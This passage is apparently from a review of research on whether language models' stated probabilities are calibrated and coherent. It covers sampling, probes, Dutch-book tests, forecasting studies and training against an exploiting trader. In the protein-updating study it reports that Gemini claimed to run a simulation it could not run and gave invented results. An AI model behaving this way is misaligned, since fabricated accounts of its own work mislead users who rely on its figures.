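In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a connection for base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to be assistants. Their training minimizes the logarithmic score, the same penalty that the accuracy argument uses.

Suppose that on questions where a model's most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Training could then reduce the average penalty on these questions by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. If each question has two possible answers, lowering the share from 70% to 60% reduces the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given way of grouping strings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty.

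The rest of their explanation is a conjecture. They expect training to find improvements that are easy to learn, and this one is easy only if the network can predict its own distribution of answers before producing the first token. It can probably do that for a question about the capital of France, but not for a mathematics problem that it solves by writing out many steps.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with 50 samples per question at T = 1. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family of models, the overconfidence appeared after training on preferences between answers, but not after ordinary training on example answers. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common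 answer to a school-level problem was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than that accuracy rate.

This is good evidence that g can track accuracy, but it doesn't establish sampling faithfulness, which requires g and c to match on each question, because calibration is an average over many questions. The training penalty also depends on which words come next in the text, whether or not they are true. If 40% of the relevant text named Sydney as the capital, a perfectly trained base model would give Sydney 0.40.

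### Four ways to read off a confidence

Sampling is only one way to look for a model's confidence. Researchers use at least four:

| Method | What researchers do | What the number measures directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Ask a question many times and group the answers by meaning | How often the model gives each answer |
| Token-based confidence | Show the model an answer and ask whether it is true | How probable "True" is as the next token, compared with "False" |
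| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | The number that it outputs on that occasion |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity | The classifier's estimate that a statement is true |

Token-based confidence requires a rule for converting word probabilities into confidence in a proposition. In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask the model whether a proposition is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, and divide by the combined probability of assent and dissent. If "yes" and its equivalents have probability 0.70, "no" and its equivalents 0.10, and everything else 0.20, the confidence is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or 0.875.

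Keeling and Street object that "everything else" includes words such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an opinion. If "probably" has probability 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine that with the 0.70 for "yes", because the word itself expresses a degree of confidence. Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out so that they can later check whether a model's "probably" matches its confidence. This is sensible, but their rule does not solve another problem that Keeling and Street raise. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, although both ask about the same proposition.

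The contestant's problem also returns here. A system that was 60% confident and always gave its best answer would put probability 1 on "yes".

A stated percentage is at least about whether a claim is true. But the model samples it from a distribution over possible replies, and another sample might give a different number. A model could also be well calibrated because it imitates how a careful person talks about uncertainty. Still, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. It evaluated them with a framework that uses a model's beliefs to predict its choices in decision problems.

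Probes are classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its output. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, using the activity of 12 models as they processed the statements. The probes' probabilities were close to coherent. For the three subject areas tested, the median adjustment needed to make them exactly coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062.

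However, the classifier learns from labels that people supply, so its success shows that the activity contains information about truth, not that the model uses it as a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also work if the activity encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Dies and colleagues provide some evidence of a link to behaviour. They measured how much the probability of each statement fell when they combined it with other statements that the model did not reject. Among statements with similar starting probabilities, those whose probabilities fell more usually also shifted more when the researchers challenged the model in conversation.

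### A test of three methods

Matta and colleagues compared the first three methods, mainly on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that generates reasoning text before its answer. They drew 16 samples per question at T = 0.5 and used the same model to group the answers by meaning. They also tested nine other models on smaller sets of questions.

To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers to 1,500 factual questions into 20 bands by confidence, compared average confidence with accuracy in each band, and took the root mean square of the differences. The second row of the table shows how often a correct answer gets more confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

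| | Sample agreement | Stated confidence | Token-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.251 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| Correct answer ranked above incorrect one | 0.825 | 0.559 | 0.596 |

Sample agreement did much better on both measures. The other two methods gave confidences close to 1 for most answers, whether right or wrong.

Such confidences can pass some tests of coherence simply because they are close to 1. If a question has two steps, the product rule requires confidence in the whole answer to equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the first. When all three are about 1, the rule approximately holds because 1 × 1 = 1. Similarly, a model can hardly be more confident on a harder question than on an easier one if its confidence on both is already close to 1.

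The failure shows up when the answers are mutually exclusive. If one sample is "Canberra" and another is "Sydney", and the model gives each a probability of 0.99 when asked about it, the total is 1.98. In the experiment, such totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for token-based confidence. Sample agreement always adds up to 1 because each answer's score is its share of the same set of samples, so that total is not evidence that the model is coherent.

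Sample agreement sometimes gave a two-step question more confidence than its easier one-step version. One such pair of questions is "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" and "In which country was David Fincher born?" Matta and colleagues reason that anyone who answers the first correctly must also be able to answer the second, so the first should never get more confidence. Under sample agreement it did for 31.0% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for the confidences that bunched near 1. In the five other models for which they give a figure, the rate under sample agreement ranged from 14% to 40%.

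The 31% is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. Suppose you think Fincher and Quentin Tarantino are equally likely to have directed the film, and you are certain that Tarantino was born in the United States but only 0.6 confident that Fincher was. Your confidence that the director was born there should be 0.8, which is higher than your 0.5 confidence in either director, so you can coherently be more confident about the harder question. Matta and colleagues define a correct answer as one that gets both steps right, but sample agreement depends only on the final answer, which can be right even if the first step is wrong.

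Chance can also produce violations. If the most common answer to each question has a true share of 0.8 and each question is sampled 16 times, the harder question will show the higher share about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations they found are not sampling noise, because one kind of inconsistency grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. But they checked this on rewordings of the same question, not on pairs of harder and easier ones. They also report that many of the drops in confidence were substantial, and noise is less likely to explain those.

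As they acknowledge, even a real violation could mean either that the model's confidences are incoherent or that sampling faithfulness is false. The second is a serious possibility here, because a reasoning model sampled at T = 0.5 meets none of the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues expect g to be calibrated.

Good calibration can mean little by itself. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller models, had a calibration error of 0.000 for its stated confidences. Its other figures suggest this was because it gave a confidence of 0 every time and never answered correctly.

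### Does a model have degrees of confidence?

If a model has no degrees of confidence, none of the four methods can measure them. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as the same kind of mental state that people have. They think it is plausible that models have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument would be that degrees of confidence explain what models can do, such as finding their way around an environment described in text. But models may instead do this using statistical patterns they have learned in language, if those patterns are good enough for the task.

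Hofweber and colleagues raise a different doubt, arguing that base models generally lack beliefs even if they represent the world. A false belief is defective, whereas falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help predict text, so a state that does this well is not defective even if it represents the world falsely. Further training that rewards truthful answers could give the same states a new purpose and make them beliefs, though Hofweber and colleagues concede that such training may reward what the human raters believe rather than what is true.

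This view fits awkwardly with the results on calibration, because it implies that base models, whose sampled answers are the best calibrated, have no beliefs for their probabilities to measure. Models that might have beliefs have usually been through the kind of training that can damage calibration.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. As *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) explains their view, ChatGPT's evidence would always be about patterns of tokens, while its conclusions would be about the world. But people also learn much of what they know from text, so the objection needs a further reason why text cannot be evidence about the world for a model.

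Others use behaviour to decide whether a model has beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* starts from the interpretationist view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. The paper finds that attributing beliefs to highly capable models is useful for predicting their choices, at least in the decision problems it studied. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions for attributing belief, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

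### Goldstein's argument against ideal rationality

In 2024, the philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argued that the way language models choose their words prevents their stated probabilities from being coherent. He assumes that a model's token probabilities respect meaning, so that its probabilities for different answers fit together. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

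| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. If someone asks the model about A, B and "A or B" in separate conversations, and it always outputs the most probable reply, it will answer 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", when the last answer should be 70%. It answers 30% for "A or B" because P2 and P3 agree on that figure and together have probability 0.6.

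If the model bets at these prices on tickets that pay 100 dollars, it buys A for 30 dollars and B for 40, and sells "A or B" for 30. The payouts cancel, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens. Drawing replies at random instead of taking the most probable one adds to the inconsistency, since the model may then give different answers to the same question.

A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses, which gives coherent probabilities of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Goldstein points out that choosing the most likely statement about a probability is a different task from estimating the probability.

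He considers three replies. The first is to ask all the questions in one conversation. Once the model has given 30% for A and 40% for B, it can take these answers into account and give 70% for "A or B". Goldstein suggests that the coherent opinions would then belong to the conversation rather than to the model, since another conversation might begin with 10% for A. Matta and colleagues, however, hold that a person who is asked about rain in one conversation, and about rain and cold in another, must still give coherent answers.

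The second reply is that a model might have coherent opinions that its output doesn't express. Goldstein answers that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a model's internal states produce whatever text is likely. He admits that a network could in principle develop something like beliefs and desires that control its token probabilities, but thinks its outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action.

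The third reply is that the model could be certain which probability to state. It could average the hypotheses before producing its reply, then give almost all its token probability to "21%". Goldstein considers this unlikely because training penalizes extreme predictions and people's statements about probability vary as much as their statements about anything else. That may be true of a base model, but further training can reward accurate forecasts instead of typical ones. A model can also write out the calculation before it states the average.

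His example also depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. If P1 had a probability above 0.5, the most probable replies would always be P1's figures, which are coherent. Even with the original numbers, averaging many replies to each question, drawn at T = 1, would give about 21%, 25% and 46%. The incoherence in this example comes from choosing a single reply, and the model's distribution over replies contains enough information to avoid it.

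## Whether language models' stated probabilities fit together

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, a 55% probability that somebody who is not a Democrat will win. These answers are incoherent whoever wins, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. We can test coherence if we know how the questions are logically related, without waiting for the results of many elections as we would to test calibration.

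*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises earlier tests of this kind. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that the probability judgements of several families of models were systematically incoherent. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues compared forecasts related by negation, conjunction or conditional probability. They found substantial violations of the rules of probability, even in models that generate reasoning before they answer, and that consistency predicted accuracy.

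Those tests covered selected rules. By de Finetti's theorem, a search for a Dutch book tests all the rules at once.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. They imagine a trader who can bet for or against each event at the model's stated probabilities, and calculate the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

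1. List the events and their stated probabilities, p₁, …, pₙ.
2. Divide the possible results into the finest cases that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in case j, and 0 if it does not.
3. Let bᵢ be the trader's stake on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The trader's profit in case j is then Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).
4. Choose the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, keeping |b₁| + … + |bₙ| to at most 1.

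This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Without the limit on stakes, the trader could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet.

In one example, a model forecast a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It assigned probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the whole range, the payout from the winning ticket covers what the trader owes on the ticket sold. If it falls outside, no ticket pays out. The trader keeps 0.0111 either way.

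The guaranteed profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent, because it equals the smallest amount by which we must allow each probability to change to make the whole set coherent. Here, raising the probability of each part by 0.0111 and lowering that of the whole by the same amount makes them agree. For a claim and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities, so the trader would earn 0.025 from the two election forecasts.

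### Forecasts of share prices

Andrews and Sarkar applied this test to 15 models on 100 stock-days, each of which pairs a company's shares with a date in late 2025, and collected 365,100 answers. The models received the last 60 daily returns but not the company's name. Four ranges for the next day's return can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked.

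The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models may have seen these returns in training, and a model that had memorised them would be both accurate and coherent. But the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that none had memorised much.

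Even GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities would have given a bettor a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days. The models gave probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent when the events were more logically connected. With the number of questions held fixed, using sets that fully split one day's event according to what happened on another day raised the average profit by 0.0021, about as much as the original average.

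Irrelevant remarks also increased the incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to each question raised the guaranteed profit, as did adding that the user had drunk coffee that morning. Two of the largest increases came from remarks that the user felt optimistic about the share and that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%.

The gut feeling is a less convincing test than the phone battery. If someone reports a 70% hunch about a rise in one conversation and a 70% hunch about no rise in another, a reasoner who gave the hunches some weight could sensibly raise both probabilities, because the evidence is different each time. The phone battery is no reason to raise both, and the optimistic remark was the same for every event.

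The models' answers were more coherent when the prompt included a count of how often past returns fell in each range, but less coherent when it included the company's name, a news headline or instructions for making the forecast.

Andrews and Sarkar ran these prompt experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B and studied only one kind of forecast. They do not know whether the 15 models would keep the same order under other prompts. Their figures also depend on which events they chose, since adding an event can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

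Their method works just as well for events far in the future. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, they found average guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues compared the probabilities that models stated in separate conversations with those they stated in a single conversation. They took questions about politics, economics and technology from a forecasting benchmark and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules. For each rule, the table shows an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro that violates it.

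| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026: 0.35 | It will not: 0.88 |
| A narrower event is no more probable than a broader one | Nvidia's shares will close below $150 on some day in 2026: 0.80 | They will close below $140: 0.90 |
| Wording makes no difference | At least 1,000 people will die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 0.03 | The death toll will reach four figures: 0.10 |

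The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question was asked in its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in view, the rate fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and 1 in 30 for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules, but that separate conversations do not share a lasting set of beliefs. This fits Goldstein's suggestion that any coherent opinions would belong to the conversation rather than the model. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.35 only has to subtract it from 1 to give a coherent probability that the proposition is false, even if 0.35 was a poor estimate.

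These violation rates probably overstate the problem. A difference of one percentage point counts as much as one of fifty, and the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, so some differences could come from random sampling. Each scenario about narrower and broader events used six thresholds, which gave a model several chances to fail. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions also had different meanings. Qwen gave 0.70 to courts "blocking" new restrictions on postal ballots and 0.60 to courts "striking them down". A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so those answers are coherent.

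### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. In one test, a model had to identify an invented protein from measurements. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and how likely each measurement was for each protein. These determined the correct posterior, which could be compared with the model's answer.

In a small example with four equally probable proteins, only two could plausibly have produced the first measurement. It had a probability density of 0.354 under one and 0.012 under the other, so Bayes' rule gives the first protein a probability of

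0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967.

Without reasoning, Gemma picked the right protein, but its answer of 0.643 was much too uncertain. When it could reason first, it calculated 0.967.

The larger experiments, which used eight proteins and a game of Twenty Questions about animals, followed the same pattern. In the game, the standard of comparison came from the model's own judgements about each animal. Without reasoning, every model eventually gave the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posteriors for the proteins, and Gemma's answers about animals stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

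Reasoning was not enough for a harder version of the protein test, in which the probabilities had no exact formula. In one case, Gemini correctly stated that it needed a simulation, described running one though it couldn't, and reported invented results. Its probability for one protein was 0.847, but the correct value was 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation and answered 0.266.

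This is good evidence that models with suitable tools can calculate posteriors. But the prompt in the protein test supplied every input to Bayes' rule, so a model could succeed without having coherent opinions of its own.

### Different ways of asking

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they measured both the probability that its next word would be "yes" instead of "no" and the probability it stated when asked for one.

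The test used 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a passage might show that a hypothesis is true, show that it is false, or leave it open. For each label, one question was whether it applied and a separate question was whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which a pair misses adding up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
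| Average of the total minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev had the smallest average error, but it was not coherent either. Its answers to identical requests varied slightly, but that variation would account for an average error of only about 0.013. Jev also gave single labels too much probability, 0.380 on average instead of 1/3. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's added up to 1.14 on average.

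Qwen's first-word probabilities for a claim and its negation usually added up to less than 1, while its stated probabilities usually added up to slightly more than 1. Because the same model erred in opposite directions, Li and colleagues attribute part of the incoherence to how they extracted the numbers. This supports the earlier point that different methods of reading a model's confidence measure different things.

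Asking Jev all ten questions about an item in one request made no difference to its coherence, but Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once removed almost all of its incoherence. The results may differ because a language model can take its earlier answers into account and Jev does not, but Jev's design is not public.

Li and colleagues tested only one language model, with its reasoning turned off, and used only one wording for each type of question. They cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

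In all three studies, the answer depended on how the researchers asked. A user who reports a model's probability for an event should therefore also report the wording, the method and what else was in the conversation. Matta and colleagues demand that answers agree across conversations. That is a reasonable standard for a forecaster, but a system that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its other answers to help it do so.

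### A test of newer models

The three studies mostly tested models weaker than the best of late 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on whether their answers obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a news source being careful, and gives the source's claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim should then have a probability of

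0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call. On 90 items, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. The least coherent model, the small Claude Haiku 5.5, differed by an average of 0.37 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, that is about nine percentage points.

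GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were more coherent with less reasoning. They used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. All seven models did well when the prompt stated every probability and they only had to calculate. Most of the incoherence arose when they had to turn phrases such as "usually" into numbers or judge claims with several parts.

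These results suggest that coherence across separate conversations has improved in at least some newer models. They do not show by how much, because Potash used different questions from the earlier studies.

### Why text prediction can produce incoherence

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that training a model to predict text can make its probabilities incoherent even if it learns perfectly. Suppose half of the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of those asserting it are formal while 80% of those denying it are informal. A perfect text predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. If these probabilities are used as prices for a ticket that pays 1 when the claim is true, a trader can buy a ticket for 0.20 in an informal conversation, sell one for 0.80 in a formal conversation, and keep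 0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

If 80% of the formal texts in a model's training data and 20% of the informal ones assert a claim, a model that predicts the text accurately will give the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in an informal one. Both numbers are correct as frequencies of text, but they cannot both be the right confidence in the claim, because a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether it is true. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove the difference, because accurate prediction requires it.

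The argument applies to a model trained only on text prediction, and further training might remove the effect. The argument also does not show that this effect caused the incoherence in any of the studies. Unreliable calculation or the method of extracting probabilities could have contributed.

### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the trader's guaranteed profit as a penalty during training. A computer would invent events with known logical relations, ask the model for their probabilities and solve the linear program. The penalty would be zero exactly when the answers were coherent, and nobody would have to supply correct answers. The computer would describe the same event in several ways to discourage sensitivity to wording. It would also keep the model in a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers in different roles should agree.

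Andrews did not test the proposal but cited earlier evidence that training can improve coherence. In one study, rewarding models for accurate forecasts reduced incoherence, even though the training did not target coherence.

Dragonevskiy trained models against a trader that could exploit inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. The main experiments used a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In the first experiment, training almost eliminated the incoherence between claims and their negations, but in two of the four runs it did so by making the model's answers less informative about which claims were true. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving 0.5 to everything, or by giving confident and consistent answers that were unrelated to the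 facts.

A second experiment added a Brier penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts. The table shows the trader's profits on new examples and includes a later test without the trader.

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from different formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

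The Brier penalty alone helped with negations but not with different formats, so improving both required the trader. The trained model was also slightly more accurate on new facts (84.8%) than the model without either penalty (83.2%). Eight of the ten runs passed the stability test.

The method was less reliable on a model with seven billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to near-chance accuracy on facts, though four later runs with adjusted settings did not. The results show that a penalty for incoherence needs to be combined with a reward for accuracy. Most of the sentences came from a few templates, so the method might not work on ordinary questions.

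### Averaging, correction and records

Averaging several answers to each question can help if the answers vary at random. The guaranteed profit from the averaged answers is never more than the average profit from the separate sets of answers. But Andrews and Sarkar found only a modest improvement from averaging five answers, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical all five times.

Potash shows why the benefit of averaging depends on the model. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average. Across rewordings of the questions, GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero, so averaging should remove much of its incoherence. Many of Gemini's errors persisted under every wording, so averaging would not remove them.

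One can also correct the answers afterwards by replacing them with the nearest coherent set. With the Brier score's measure of distance, this lowers the total Brier score whichever claims are true, as the accuracy argument showed, but it does not guarantee more correct verdicts. Dragonevskiy tried a correction that used the linear program's measure of distance and counted a verdict as correct if the probability was on the right side of 1/2. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for claims paired with a rewording.

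This kind of correction requires someone to collect the related answers first. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems used in science should keep an explicit record of their beliefs that people could inspect and that would carry over between conversations. They have not built or tested such a system.

Their evidence on a related method is mixed. BED-LLM, an existing program for games such as Twenty Questions, keeps the list of hypotheses outside the model and calculates the probabilities itself. Newer models with reasoning did about as well without it. But the comparison covered only single games, so it does not show whether a record would help across conversations, where the models had more trouble.

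### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. In the test with three labels, a system could pass every check without reading the passage by giving 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each negation.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about models that update on new data in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*. They call a model coherent if its present prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the update. Correcting incoherence "removes inconsistency, not inaccuracy", because the model's expectations may be wrong. In models that choose which data to collect next, they found that incoherence often changed the choice. How much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

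In Potash's results, GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent of the seven models, with an average gap of 0.08 in log-odds between its direct and calculated answers. Its direct answers still differed from the correct probabilities by an average of 0.34, about four times as much.

Incoherence is still a useful warning, because larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors in all seven models. Part of this is unavoidable, since at least one of two conflicting answers to the same question must be wrong. But the conflict alone does not show which one, so someone who finds it in a new case needs other evidence to decide which number to use. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash was most incoherent, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error.
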